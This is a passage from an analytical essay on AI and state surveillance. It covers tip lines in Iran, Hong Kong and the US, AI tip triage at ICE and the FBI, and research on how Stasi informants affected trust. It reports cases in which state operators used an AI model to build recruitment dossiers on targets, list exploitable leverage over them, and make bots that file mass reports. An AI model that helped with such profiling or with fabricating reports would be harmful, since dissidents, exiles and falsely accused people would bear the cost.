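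Anthropic describes the operator as aligned with the Chinese government because the targets matched the priorities of Chinese state security, but gives no confidence level for that judgement. It has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than part of it. Anthropic does not report that anyone took the money or delivered information, so the case shows only an attempt at recruitment.

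Still, this operator had an estimate of each candidate's worries before sending the first message, whereas Stasi officers often had only outward facts about a candidate. Nobody outside the operation knows how accurate those estimates were. A few days of chat is also a poor basis for judging a source, because someone who needs money and has never met the buyer can easily invent reports.

The best evidence here that AI complements informants is that the operator, who had access to more than 100 chat groups and a model that could read them, still tried to pay people for information about the units. Presumably the groups didn't contain it. But this was a foreign country, where China does not control the cameras or the phone networks. Police working in their own country can collect far more without recruiting anyone.

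In this operation, AI replaced the translator, regional specialist and analysts a recruiter would once have needed. This lets agencies that never had such staff recruit informants abroad.

### From data to pressure

Other operations collected material that could help pressure people. In the Chinese religious affairs operation that Anthropic describes, the dossier template had a place for the target's scandals and for *zhuāshǒu*, roughly "grab handles", a Communist Party term for exploitable leverage. Some of the targets were private citizens. An agency can use such leverage to recruit people, but also to silence or discredit them. Anthropic does not report that anyone used it.

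Iran's security forces also gathered a great deal of private data during and after the Israeli airstrikes of June 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) includes a statement from someone the security forces released after photographing and filming everything on the person's phone. It also describes a human rights defender whom intelligence officers arrested at home, threatened, and offered a lighter sentence in return for cooperation. The defender refused, but the offer relied on the threat of prison, and the investigators do not connect it with any intercepted data.

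In another Iranian example, a state monitoring unit texted social media users, accusing them of joining groups linked to terrorists and telling them to leave or face prosecution. The authorities could have asked these people to stay and inform on the other members. They may have recruited other users this way without outsiders hearing about it. In the known messages, though, the state used its data to frighten people away from the groups, which also removed potential informants.

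There is good evidence that AI can prepare an approach to a potential informant, but much less that it leads to recruitment. Evidence of recruitment would be hard to get because informants and their handlers both have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Reporting by app and hotline

Reporting has become much easier, though often because of simpler technology than AI.

Iran's Nazer app lets the police and members of the public vetted by the authorities report women in vehicles who are not wearing the compulsory headscarf (hijab). According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), a user enters the place, the time and the number plate. The app then flags the vehicle for the police and immediately texts the registered owner a warning that the police will impound the vehicle if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 the authorities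 extended the app from private cars to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

A Nazer user can report a stranger at a traffic light because the vehicle register provides a name and phone number, whereas someone who denounced a neighbour to the Stasi had to know who the neighbour was. The register can provide the wrong name, since the woman reported may not own the car. In UN News (2025), Shaheen Sardar Ali, one of the investigators, described "normal citizens" filing complaints against women who had merely passed by. Because the authorities vet these citizens and they can report repeatedly, they resemble informants more than one-off denouncers, although they may never meet a handler.

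The investigators do not say how many reports people made through Nazer. They cite a human rights organisation's count of at least 618 arrests of women in 2024 under a related police campaign, but those arrests may not have resulted from reports made through the app.

Machines can detect the same offence. Iranian authorities began using drones to look for uncovered women in April 2024, and reportedly installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university that month. Contracts that Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) examined with other journalists show that the authorities secretly bought FindFace in 2019, a Russian program that can identify a face in a public place within seconds.

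The government extended Nazer five months after it sent up the drones, which suggests that machines had not made citizen reports redundant. One reason may be that drones and cameras still miss most of what happens inside a bus or a taxi. Another may be that the government wants people to take part, which cameras cannot achieve. The UN investigators write that it presents monitoring women as a civic responsibility.

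During the airstrikes of June 2025, the Iranian police, the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry urged people to report suspicious individuals and activities that seemed to support Israel. In August a police spokesman announced 21,000 arrests of "suspects". Of these, 261 (just over 1 per cent) were accused of espionage, and 2,774 were foreign nationals. The authorities did not reveal how many of the arrests began with a tip, so the figures don't measure how well the public spotted spies. But an appeal to report anyone who seems suspicious is likely to produce many reports about people who have done nothing wrong, particularly minorities and foreigners.

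Hong Kong has published better figures. In November 2020, a few months after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, the police opened a hotline for reporting violations by text message, email and WeChat. It received more than 10,000 messages in its first week, Leung reported at the time, though a government source said some were repeats. The total had passed 380,000 by the end of 2022, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023), and 1.1 million by the end of 2025, according to *National Security*, a chapter of the Hong Kong Police Force's annual review. In April 2026 the security secretary put it at 1.2 million, according to TVB News' *Security Chief* (2026).

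| Period | Tips | National security arrests | Tips per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | over 380,000 | 236 | about 1,600 |
| 2023 to 2025 | about 720,000 | 149 | about 4,800 |

The police received more tips each month in the second period than in the first, but made fewer arrests. These arrests include those made before the hotline opened and any made without a tip, so the number of tips for each arrest that resulted from one must be higher than the overall ratio of tips to arrests. About 60 per cent of the people arrested were prosecuted.

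Some tips may have been useful without leading to an arrest. Officers could have used them to watch people or build files, and the police say the tips made "substantial contributions". Several people may also have reported the same post or shop. Still, the hotline brings in 20,000 messages a month for about four arrests, so most of what it collects is not evidence of crimes. The government learns from it who is willing to report, and everyone else learns that such people exist.

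Beidollahkhani mentions in his essay for Small Wars Journal that online denunciations have accompanied wartime censorship and repression in Russia, but he doesn't say how many there were or what came of them. Russia is a useful comparison because its AI surveillance is patchy, and people there have evidently not needed a comprehensive AI system to start denouncing each other online. Investigators use face recognition, and software can transcribe intercepted phone calls. But by May 2026 the authorities had connected only about 7 per cent of the country's 15 million cameras to AI, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. The FSB, the domestic security service, also commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to search the media for activists and forecast protests, but the contractor never finished it.

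### Sorting what comes in

A hotline that anyone can use soon receives more tips than its staff can read, and an unread tip is as useless as the files the Stasi never opened. AI should make the largest difference in reading these tips.

The best official records come from the United States, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), takes tips by telephone and through an online form. Some of these tips concern trafficking or terrorism, and American courts and newspapers can examine what ICE does in a way that nobody can in Iran. But both countries handle denunciations in much the same way.

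ICE expects 515,358 people a year to fill in the tip form, according to its 2025 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*. Analysts search immigration and police databases for the people named in the tips, write reports, and pass leads to the responsible office. The accompanying cost estimate, ICE's *Supporting Statement A Suspicious/Criminal Activity Tip Reporting*, allows 30 minutes of staff time per tip. That comes to 257,679 hours and about $22 million a year, or the work of roughly 124 full-time employees.

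ICE now expects more tips, so it has raised its estimate of the time people spend filling in the tip form from 35,637 to 94,482 hours a year. At 11 minutes per tip, the old estimate implies about 194,000 tips a year. ICE says more police officers are filling in the form too, so the increase isn't only in denunciations by the public.

The government has encouraged the rise. DHS gave the tip line more staff and resources in June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. It has also invited people to report abusive former partners, according to Marcus's *Homeland Security urges Americans to report former lovers to ICE*, which puts the number of calls at about 15,000 a month. Victims of abuse have good reason to want protection, but the invitation also reaches people who are merely angry with an ex, and private quarrels have always produced many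 denunciations.

ICE now uses AI to process these tips. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) lists "AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing" in DHS's AI inventory. The system is Palantir software that uses commercial language models to review and categorise tips, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The inventory gives its purpose as saving time. It is unclear how much time it saves, because ICE's cost estimate from a few weeks earlier still assumes that an analyst spends half an hour on each tip.

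ICE also redesigned the form, which used to have a single text box of up to a thousand characters. It now has optional fields for details such as a phone number, a vehicle and an immigration file number. ICE made the change mainly for police officers, but it shows how a form can make reports easier to use even without a language model. An analyst can use a file number to find a record directly, but has to work out whom "the man with the white van" refers to.

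The FBI uses AI to sort the tips it receives. In 2024 its deputy director said it was receiving about 4,000 tips a day by phone and email, and had once received more than 7,000 in a day (The Washington Times, 2024). The Justice Department's AI inventory lists a system that identifies, prioritises and processes tips so that urgent threats reach officers quickly. By May 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, was describing a more extensive system. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, he wrote that AI transcribes each call, summarises the threat, searches for related complaints and scores every tip. He credited the process with stopping a mass shooting at a school in North Carolina.

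One such success could justify the whole system, but it is not evidence of how often the score is wrong. FedScoop obtained documents that mention mistakes the FBI's tool can make. A low score for a real threat is the more dangerous mistake, because it may mean nobody reads the tip in time. In a system that hunts dissidents, a high score for a malicious letter matters more, because it sends officers to an innocent person's door.

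Comparing complaints can also mislead, because matching complaints are not always independent. They may come from two sisters who are angry with the same man.

American rules require extra safeguards for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. DHS has exempted many systems on the grounds that they only support such decisions. But if officers have time to follow up only a hundred tips out of a thousand, a system that just ranks the tips can still determine whom they investigate.

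### Does AI amplify informing or make it redundant?

Beidollahkhani's essay makes the broadest case that AI amplifies human informing. He argues that technology can identify patterns, but people still have to interpret information, report suspicious behaviour and enforce social norms. He also argues that no algorithm can produce the willingness or fear that leads people to watch each other. His example is China, where neighbourhood committees, workplace reporting and digital monitoring reinforce each other. He expects authoritarian states to combine AI with decentralised reporting by citizens, because he thinks surveillance works best where people already fear one another.

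The evidence from apps and tip lines is consistent with this account, but also with others. Beidollahkhani shows that digital surveillance and informing coexist, but they would do so even if neither affected how well the other worked. He gives no figures showing that AI makes informants more productive. His argument is more persuasive about spreading fear than about gathering information, because even an informant who reports nothing can frighten people.

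Critics could reply that easily collected machine evidence makes most tips redundant. This is most likely for things that a sensor or database can record. If a camera can see that a driver is not wearing a headscarf, the police don't need a passer-by to report it. ICE has another Palantir tool, ELITE, which extracts information from records such as warrants and gives officers addresses. A tip that only gives somebody's address is less useful once the agency can find it without help. A tip about what somebody said at a family dinner is still useful unless a device recorded the remark.

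Machine evidence can also expose false tips. Suppose a man writes to the police that his business rival attended a secret meeting on Tuesday night. If phone records show that the rival's phone was at home all evening, an analyst can doubt the tip within minutes, though the rival might have left the phone there. A Stasi officer might have needed another informant to check the tip. Such checks would make spiteful denunciations less useful, but they would help a handler with many informants identify the honest ones.

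It also requires police who want to know the truth. The Gestapo did not need its denouncers to be sincere, and AI makes insincere reports easier to use. If a report leads the police to search somebody's old messages, they will probably find something to object to, even if the original accusation was invented. In the United States, a caller might falsely accuse a neighbour of theft, and a database search might then show that the neighbour has overstayed a visa, so the lie would still get the neighbour into trouble. This is the most worrying form of complementarity, because the data makes a report useful whether or not it is true.

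AI could also reduce the value of tips by making them easy to fake. The operator in the Syria case planned coordinated mass complaints against Uyghur journalists in exile, and an Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that files mass reports against Telegram accounts. The Iranian reports went to a platform rather than the police, but anyone who can generate a thousand of them can also send a thousand fake tips to a hotline. The police would then need AI to find the tips written by real people.

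A useful test of whether AI amplifies informing would be how often, in cases where the police acted, a person had supplied something important that was not already in the data. The number of tips can't settle the question, since people may keep sending reports that nobody needs. If AI complements human reports, they should lead to action more often once an agency has the software, and should still contribute something new. If machine evidence is replacing them, the share of cases that depend on a human report should fall, even if the number of tips rises. Arrests alone would be a poor measure because police can arrest more people based on false reports, so the comparison should also include how many accusations turned out to be true.

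A fair test would compare offices that received the software early with similar offices that received it later, much as Thomson compared Polish districts. The necessary records probably exist. Internal ICE data that Reuters reviewed shows more than 800 arrests following tips from airport security officials between January 2025 and February 2026, according to The McDowell News (2026). If ICE can trace arrests to another agency's tips, it could presumably trace them to tips from the public too.

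## Does being watched by machines damage trust less than being watched by neighbours?

Interpersonal trust is the expectation that other people, including strangers, will not exploit or betray you. Informants damage it because they are friends and colleagues who do betray people. Cameras and language models are not friends or colleagues of the people they watch, so a state that watches its citizens through machines might leave their trust in each other intact. That depends partly on how much informants damaged trust, and on whether the betrayal or the watching caused the damage.

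### Neighbouring counties, different Stasi offices

The best causal evidence comes from *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), which examines whether East Germans who had lived among more informants still trusted people less after reunification.

Comparing counties with many informants to counties with few would not show whether informants damaged trust, because the Stasi did not spread them at random. If it recruited more of them in places with a lively civic life, where people already trusted each other, informants would look harmless. In the raw figures they do look harmless, since people from counties with more informants trusted strangers slightly more.

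The economists got round this problem by pairing counties that touched across a district border in East Germany and comparing the people who had lived in them in 1989. The country had 15 districts, each made up of counties. The central government made all the laws and the districts carried them out, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, and some recruited far more informants than others. So the Stasi's methods changed at a district border, while most other policies stayed the same.

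A county could still have more informants than its neighbour for local reasons, such as a troublesome factory. The economists therefore predicted each county's informant density from the average of the other counties in its district, and used that prediction instead of the actual density. A factory in one county doesn't change the average of the others, so the prediction should reflect the district office's policy.

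The people came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has questioned East German households since June 1990. It records where they lived before the Wall fell, so the economists could follow them even if they moved away. The economists also found that in the 1920s and 1930s, before East Germany existed, the counties that later had more informants did not differ systematically from their paired counties in voter turnout, unemployment or religion.

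On average, 0.38 per cent of a county's population were informants actively engaged in spying, the kind the economists counted for their main results. The standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differed, was 0.14 percentage points. An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation and strengthened negative reciprocity, the readiness to repay unfair treatment in kind, by 0.18 of a standard deviation. It also reduced the earnings of people in work by 84 euros a month, increased the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points, and made them 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote.

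The effect on any one person's trust is small. If trust follows a bell curve, someone with median trust in the more heavily watched county would rank at about the 46th percentile in the other county.

The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), reaches the same conclusions. Malfetano's (2024) lecture slides about the article list the same figures for trust, reciprocity, income and unemployment.

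### What the border comparison leaves open

Lichter and colleagues compare counties that had more surveillance with counties that had less. Even in the least watched county, informants made up 0.12 per cent of the population. The researchers calculate that Stasi surveillance could explain up to half of the income gap between East and West Germany, but this assumes that the effect stays the same down to zero informants, where they have no data.

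The survey also asked about trust in strangers, in 2003 and 2008 only. Informants mostly betrayed people who knew them. Someone whose best friend had informed on them might trust friends less but strangers as much as before, and the question would not detect that change.

Lichter and colleagues use informant density as a stand-in for Stasi activity as a whole, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with machines. The Stasi's use of other methods also varied by district. Magdeburg had 8 per cent of East Germany's population but 17 per cent of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped. The study's results barely change when political arrests are taken into account. The effect of wiretaps is harder to separate out, because the figures cited are for whole districts, and 15 districts are too few for a reliable comparison. So the study can't show that people lost trust because others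 betrayed them, rather than because they were watched or were punished for what the Stasi found out.

The loss of income has a similar problem. The Stasi kept some people out of university and had others dismissed, which would have reduced their earnings even without any loss of trust. Lichter and colleagues think lower trust also contributed. They cite as suggestive evidence that the people who were youngest in 1989 lost at least as much education as older people, although they had the best chance to catch up after reunification.

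### A second team finds no loss of trust

In *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022) used the same survey and also paired counties across district borders. They found no effect on trust in strangers.

| Effect of one standard deviation more informants | Lichter and colleagues | D’Acunto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.098 lower | 0.001 higher, not significant |
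| Income | about 5 per cent lower (individuals in work) | no difference (households) |
| Chance of a university-level education | 3.4 points lower, not significant | 0.7 points lower, not significant |
| Far-left or far-right views | slightly more common, marginally significant | 3.7 points less common |
| Willingness to take risks | no effect | no effect |

D'Acunto and colleagues don't explain why their result on trust differs. They left out the step that predicts a county's informants from the rest of its district, but this can't be the main reason, because Lichter and colleagues got almost the same result for trust with or without it.

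Who was sampled probably matters more. D'Acunto's team looked only at heads of households, added the children of the original respondents, and used data up to 2018. Lichter's team found smaller effects among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi, so including them should bring the average effect closer to zero.

The two teams also adjusted for different characteristics of the counties, such as their industries and their history of protest. In Lichter's paper, the estimated effect on trust was −0.040 before these adjustments, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.091 afterwards. If the paired counties were as alike as the design requires, the adjustments should not have changed the estimate much, though some of the change could be chance.

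Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. The margin of error around D'Acunto's estimate runs from roughly −0.09 to +0.09. If both teams measured trust on the same scale, Lichter's estimate of −0.098 falls just outside that range, but its own margin of error, roughly −0.16 to −0.03, overlaps with it. The conflict over income is harder to attribute to chance, although one team measured individual earnings and the other measured household earnings.

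It therefore seems plausible that informants reduced trust between East Germans, but this isn't settled, and the exact figure of 0.1 deserves little weight. Other studies don't settle it either. In 2010, Jacob and Tyrell linked Stasi surveillance to weaker social ties, but they compared places without accounting for how the Stasi chose where to recruit.

D'Acunto and colleagues think the main legacy was conformity. People from heavily watched counties described themselves as less impulsive and less inquisitive. They were no less religious, but they went to church less often, and the East German state had disapproved of churchgoing. Some other results fit the label more loosely. For example, D'Acunto and colleagues also count not being a vegetarian as conformity. The two teams reached opposite findings on political extremes, so the conformity result needs the same caution as the one on trust.

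If it is right, though, it weakens the hope that machines would do less harm. Fear of betrayal makes people avoid each other, but people conform because they may be watched, even if the watcher isn't a friend.

### Surveillance at the time, or the truth afterwards?

East Germans got the right to read their own Stasi files in 1992, and the survey first measured trust in strangers eleven years later, so lower trust could come from living among informants or from finding out who they had been.

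Lichter and colleagues argue that the harm came before the files were opened. Interest in politics was already lower in heavily watched counties in the years right after reunification, and so was turnout in the 1990 elections, when the files were still closed. This is good evidence about political life but weaker evidence about trust, which the survey did not measure until after a decade of revelations.

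Where there were more informants, people also had more to discover in their files afterwards. D'Acunto and colleagues found that one standard deviation more informants was associated with a 0.6 standard deviation increase in people inspecting their own files. The survey answers from 2003 and 2008 could reflect both living among informants and later reading the files, and the data don't separate the two.

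One marriage separates them to some extent. In *The Stasi's Long Shadow*, Feffer (2013) interviewed Vera Lengsfeld, a dissident who helped found a peace group in the Pankow district of Berlin in 1981. One evening shortly before Christmas, when the files were still closed, a newspaper publisher phoned to tell her that his paper would report the next day that her husband, Knud Wollenberger, had been a Stasi informant. Her husband denied it when she asked him, but by the following evening she knew it was true, and the marriage ended.

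Wollenberger had seemed a devoted husband and stepfather. According to The Independent's obituary, *Knud Wollenberger*, he had reported on his wife, her son and her colleagues, and passed on the most intimate details of their marriage. Ten years after she found out, he told her that he had cooperated because he feared she would be arrested and thought he could prevent it. She believed him because he had done all he could to keep her from the demonstration where the police arrested her in 1988.

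Some of her friends had known for a year, having heard about it through Wollenberger's handler, and had not warned her. More than two decades later she still didn't know why, and still thought it was very wrong. The Stasi's secret damaged these friendships even though the Stasi no longer existed by then.

Learning the truth damaged Lengsfeld's marriage, but her peace group had been damaged years earlier, without anyone needing to learn it. She lost her job in 1983, while most members who had done the same things kept theirs. In her account, the Stasi treated people differently on purpose, so that they would wonder why and suspect each other.

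Lengsfeld told Feffer that she would never have opened her file by choice. But she thinks it was right to open the files, because they helped other people recover. Someone who blamed themselves for losing a job could find out that the Stasi had arranged the dismissal.

### How many East Germans felt watched?

Lengsfeld expected the Stasi's attention from the moment she signed a protest letter. Most East Germans never signed one, and historians disagree about how much the Stasi affected them.

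Lichter and colleagues quote several accounts of a society full of suspicion. Gary Bruce writes that the vast majority of citizens had direct contact with the Stasi several times in their lives. Jens Reich, a former dissident, compared the Stasi's presence to a scratching T-shirt. Mary Fulbrook writes of "perpetual insecurity in personal relationships". But Fulbrook also describes people in the 1960s and 1970s who tried to make the best of socialism, and has argued elsewhere that many East Germans remember leading ordinary lives.

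Survey data give some support to historians who doubt that most people in East Germany felt constantly watched. In 2018 the German Socio-Economic Panel asked about 600 people who had lived there whether they had noticed being spied on, whether anyone had denounced them, and whether the Stasi had ever approached them. On each question, at least half gave the lowest answer on a scale from 0 to 3, according to summary figures from D'Acunto and colleagues.

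People gave these answers almost thirty years later, and the answers don't prove that the Stasi had little influence. A person who never said anything risky may have had no reason to notice it. People from counties with more informants did recall more surveillance, so their memories were accurate to some degree.

The doubters and the economists may also both be right. A fall in average trust of 0.1 of a standard deviation could mean that everybody in a county became very slightly more wary, or that one person in ten became much more wary and the rest didn't change. In the second case, informants badly damaged the trust of a minority, and replacing them with machines could prevent that damage only for that minority.

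### Why machines might spare friendships

Lichter and colleagues expect their findings on trust between people to matter less for electronic surveillance. They think trust in institutions could still suffer, and mention that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, people didn't know which communications companies they could trust.

Suppose you want to complain about the president to a friend over lunch. If the state relies on informants, you have to wonder whether your friend might report you. If it listens only through phones, you have to check whether there is one within earshot. You can both leave your phones at home, so a friend who might have informed on you under the Stasi is now helping you avoid surveillance.

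With software to read Lengsfeld's letters and listen to her calls, the Stasi might have learned much of what her husband reported without using him. She would have been just as exposed, and angry with the state, but she would not have had to ask why the father of her children had informed on her.

This argument assumes that the state gives up its informants. China has installed hundreds of millions of cameras and kept millions of informants, so a Chinese citizen having lunch with a friend has to worry about being monitored through a phone and reported by the friend. If handlers also use surveillance data to find people they can pressure into informing, a friend's debts or family troubles become another reason to be careful around them.

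### Why suspicion may spread anyway

Even without informants, surveillance by machines would affect friendships, because most of the devices that could listen belong to somebody. A loyal friend can expose you by forgetting to switch off a phone. You might think as well of this friend as before but tell them less. In a group that asks everyone to leave their phones outside, a member who keeps theirs because of a sick child may look like an informant.

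AI personas add a different worry. The online equivalent of the survey question about strangers is whether you would trust someone you have met only in a chat group. Once people know that the police run fake activists, a real activist who joins a group has to overcome the suspicion of being fake.

People may also be unable to tell who gave them away. Suppose five friends have dinner, and a week later the police question one of them about a joke he told there. If only a person could have passed it on, he has four suspects, each with a one in four chance of being the informant. If a phone on the table is as likely to be the source as the four friends combined, the chance for each friend falls to one in eight, so for any single leak he has less reason to suspect innocent friends.

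But software could cause many more leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years a man's friends betray him once and software exposes him nine times. If he knew this, he would blame his friends for one leak in ten and be right on average. If he thinks each leak is as likely to come from a friend as from a phone, he will expect to find five betrayals where there was one. So the same surveillance can damage trust a little or a lot, depending on where people believe the leaks come from.

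The state controls most of the information about how it caught someone. It has reasons to hide what its software can do, since people who know will avoid it, and hinting that somebody talked is an easy way to do that. It may also want to set people against each other. The trick that Lengsfeld describes, punishing some members of a group and not others, doesn't need an informant. If the police learn of a plan from a phone and arrest everyone except one person, the others will probably suspect that person.

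Which of these effects is stronger may depend on how close the people are. Friends of twenty years may readily blame the phone rather than each other, because they have a lot of other evidence about one another that people who joined the same group last month lack. Machines might then do less harm than informants to old friendships and more to friendships that are just forming.

### Experiments with human and machine watchers

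Most experiments on human and algorithmic monitoring concern work. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, examined when employees accept having their behaviour tracked. Their title suggests that people may prefer a machine because a person who watches them also forms an opinion of them.

In four experiments, Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people reacted worse when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. In one experiment, 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In two others, with 157 and 117 people, participants came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

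People under algorithmic surveillance felt less in control of what they did in three of the four experiments, and criticised the surveillance more in all three experiments without the imaginary call centre. They performed worse in the two experiments that gave them a task, and said they were more inclined to resist in the other two. The call-centre participants minded the algorithm less if its purpose was to help them improve rather than judge them.

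This counts against the idea that people hardly notice a machine, but it is weak evidence about friendship, because the participants knew who was watching them and the human watcher was not a friend deceiving them. Schlund and Zitek measured autonomy and resistance, which concern the person's relationship with whoever does the monitoring. An experiment closer to the Stasi's methods would let participants find out that something they said in confidence had been passed on. The researchers could tell some participants that a teammate had done it, tell others that software had, and leave a third group guessing. They could then measure how willing the participants were to cooperate with their teammates in the next task. The third group would be the most interesting, because most citizens of a surveillance state would be in that position.

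*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) measured trust in three rounds of data from 435 Europeans who do paid tasks online. Those who felt that algorithms were watching them had less trust and thought they were treated less fairly. These workers rarely meet each other, so the trust in question is presumably mostly trust in the company or its clients. That would fit Lichter's expectation that electronic surveillance damages trust in institutions.

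Results from the workplace may not carry over to the secret police, partly because an employee who hates the monitoring software can look for another job. Liu, in *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, compared how people feel about surveillance by governments, companies and other people, and concluded that the context makes an important difference.

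### Interviews with people under surveillance

Interviews give a closer view of the lives of people whom a state is actually watching. For *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had been targets of state-sponsored surveillance. They studied chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful speech or contact because they think they may be watched. They write that there has been little research on these effects, particularly in Africa.

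Stevens and colleagues include the harm to people who merely believe they are under surveillance. These people may be wrong about whether they are being watched, and also about whether a machine or a neighbour is watching. Someone who can't tell which it is may keep away from both software and people. But interviews with targets can't show how common such fears are among everyone else, or whether the people interviewed would have felt safer with their friends if the state had used only machines.

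There is also some evidence of chilling effects in a democracy. Lichter and colleagues cite a 2014 American survey in which many people said they had changed how they used phones or the internet after Snowden's revelations. The optimistic argument predicts such changes in device use, but this finding doesn't show whether these people also became more careful with their friends.

### What it would take to find out

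None of these experiments and interviews measures how AI surveillance changes trust between citizens, the way the Stasi studies tried to for informants. D'Acunto and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers could not yet observe people's choices over a long period of pervasive digital surveillance, because it had only just begun. Only a few years have passed since then, whereas the Stasi studies looked at people who had lived under surveillance for decades.

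A good study would need places that differed only in when they got AI surveillance, and a count of the informants in each. Xinjiang would be a poor choice even if researchers could work there freely, because the authorities introduced the software and sent officials into people's homes in the same few years. The study should ask people how much they trust friends and neighbours as well as strangers, and whom they blame when the authorities learn something. Otherwise, researchers could find that trust had fallen without knowing whether people suspected their friends of informing or thought their friends' phones were being monitored.

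It would also be hard to get honest answers. Frightened citizens would not confide in a stranger asking about trust, so people in the places where trust is most damaged might give the safest answers or refuse most often. Interviewers for the German survey could ask their questions freely because the Stasi was gone, and economists could count its informants because its archives were open.

Open archives also let people stop guessing who informed on them. The Detail's *The spying victim and the painful truth* tells the story of Lutz, whom the Stasi had kept a file on for nearly thirty years. He wanted to know whether friends or colleagues had betrayed him. Over three days he read more than a thousand pages and discovered that the informant "Gerhard Schneider" was his brother Henning. It was a terrible thing to learn, but he could stop wondering. In a state that listens through machines, a man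 in his position might suspect a friend for thirty years when the information came from a phone. He could find out that his friend was innocent only if the state kept a record of its sources and somebody later opened it.

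## Does surveillance prevent dissent, and does AI change the answer?

Suppose 20 people want to plan a protest in a country where one person in 90 informs, as in East Germany. If they are a random sample of the population, the chance that none of them is an informant is (89/90)^20, or about 80 per cent. For a group of 100, it is about 33 per cent.

Secret police don't recruit at random, though. If one in ten people in dissident circles informs, a group of 20 has only about a 12 per cent chance of containing no informant. One in 90 is probably too high for the population as a whole, because Lichter and colleagues counted only about 0.38 per cent of East Germans as actively spying.

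| Share of people who inform | Group of 5 | Group of 20 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent (active informants) | 98% | 93% | 68% |
| One in 90 (all registered informants) | 95% | 80% | 33% |
| One in 10 (a targeted milieu) | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |

*Chance that a random group contains no informant*

Dissidents can protect themselves from informants by keeping their groups small, but a protest needs a lot of people, so at some point the organisers have to tell strangers about it.

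When software reads a group's messages, a chat between two people is as exposed as one between a hundred, so the group's safety depends on the channel rather than its size. If members talk only in person and leave their phones at home, the software collects nothing about their plans, however many of them there are. Size then matters only because people are careless. If each of 20 members remembers to leave the phone behind 95 per cent of the time, the chance that nobody forgets is 36 per cent.

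In a state that uses both informants and surveillance software, organisers need a small group to reduce the risk of informants and a channel the software can't monitor. These limits make it hard for a movement to grow, because the easiest way to reach thousands of people is online, where the software can detect it.

Surveillance doesn't necessarily lead to fewer protests. The police still have to stop the plans they discover, and people who notice the police watching them may get angry rather than frightened.

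### Strikes in Poland

*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2021; corrected 2024) argues that surveillance may even have caused protests in communist Poland.

Hager and Krakowski studied Upper Silesia, a region in southern Poland with 297 municipalities and unusually detailed secret police records. They counted the secret police officers in each municipality from 1945 to 1989. These officers recruited and ran informants, so their number gives a rough idea of how many informants there were. They measured protest using 276 strikes by the independent trade union Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. They measured sabotage using the value of unpaid Saturday work per inhabitant. This work was officially voluntary but in practice compulsory, and people who resented it often signed the attendance list and then did nothing, so a low value suggests that many were shirking.

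Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 less sabotage. When the researchers compared the same municipality across years, the figure for protest rose to 0.16.

But the secret police would naturally send officers to towns where they expected strikes. To find out whether officers caused strikes, the researchers needed something that affected where the secret police were strong but was unrelated to how rebellious the inhabitants were, and they used priests.

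From 1946 the secret police pressed Catholic priests to spy for them, often choosing men who drank or had fallen out with their bishops. Some of these priests passed on what they heard in confession, and the secret police used it to blackmail parishioners into informing. In the Katowice area, the number of informants rose from 2 to 14 in the first two months of 1952.

The Church assigned priests to towns mostly before this programme began, and usually to replace someone who had retired, so whether a town had a priest who would give in and spy was close to chance. Comparing towns with and without such priests is a bit like an experiment, as long as a spying priest in the 1950s affected strikes in the 1980s only by strengthening the secret police.

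The calculation first predicts the number of officers from the presence of a spying priest, then relates that prediction to protest. In the original article, each additional officer raised protest by 0.154 of a standard deviation after adjustments for local conditions such as wealth and industry. But in 2024, Hager and Krakowski reported that they had made these adjustments only in the first step. Making them in both steps reduces the estimate to 0.038, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to +0.14. The estimated reduction in sabotage grows from 0.128 to 0.171.

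The researchers point out that the corrected analysis has few observations and was only one of several pieces of evidence. Without adjustments, the estimate is still 0.177. But the analysis used priests to show that officers caused strikes rather than followed them, and the corrected figures no longer show this. The case that surveillance caused protest now depends mainly on a correlation and on what dissidents said about their motives.

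Many dissidents said they were angry. In 62 testimonies, the Polish word for "furious" was the emotion word most closely associated with surveillance.

Others protested to prove that they weren't informants. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that an opposition group met there. The group's members suspected him of working for the secret police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He did, and they let him in. At the university in Katowice, students put their names on notice boards and made their demands in public because they thought this would make it harder to conspire against them. In briefings from the time, the secret police admitted that informants there became less important. An informant has little to reveal about a group that does everything openly, so such a group doesn't need to worry about the odds in the table.

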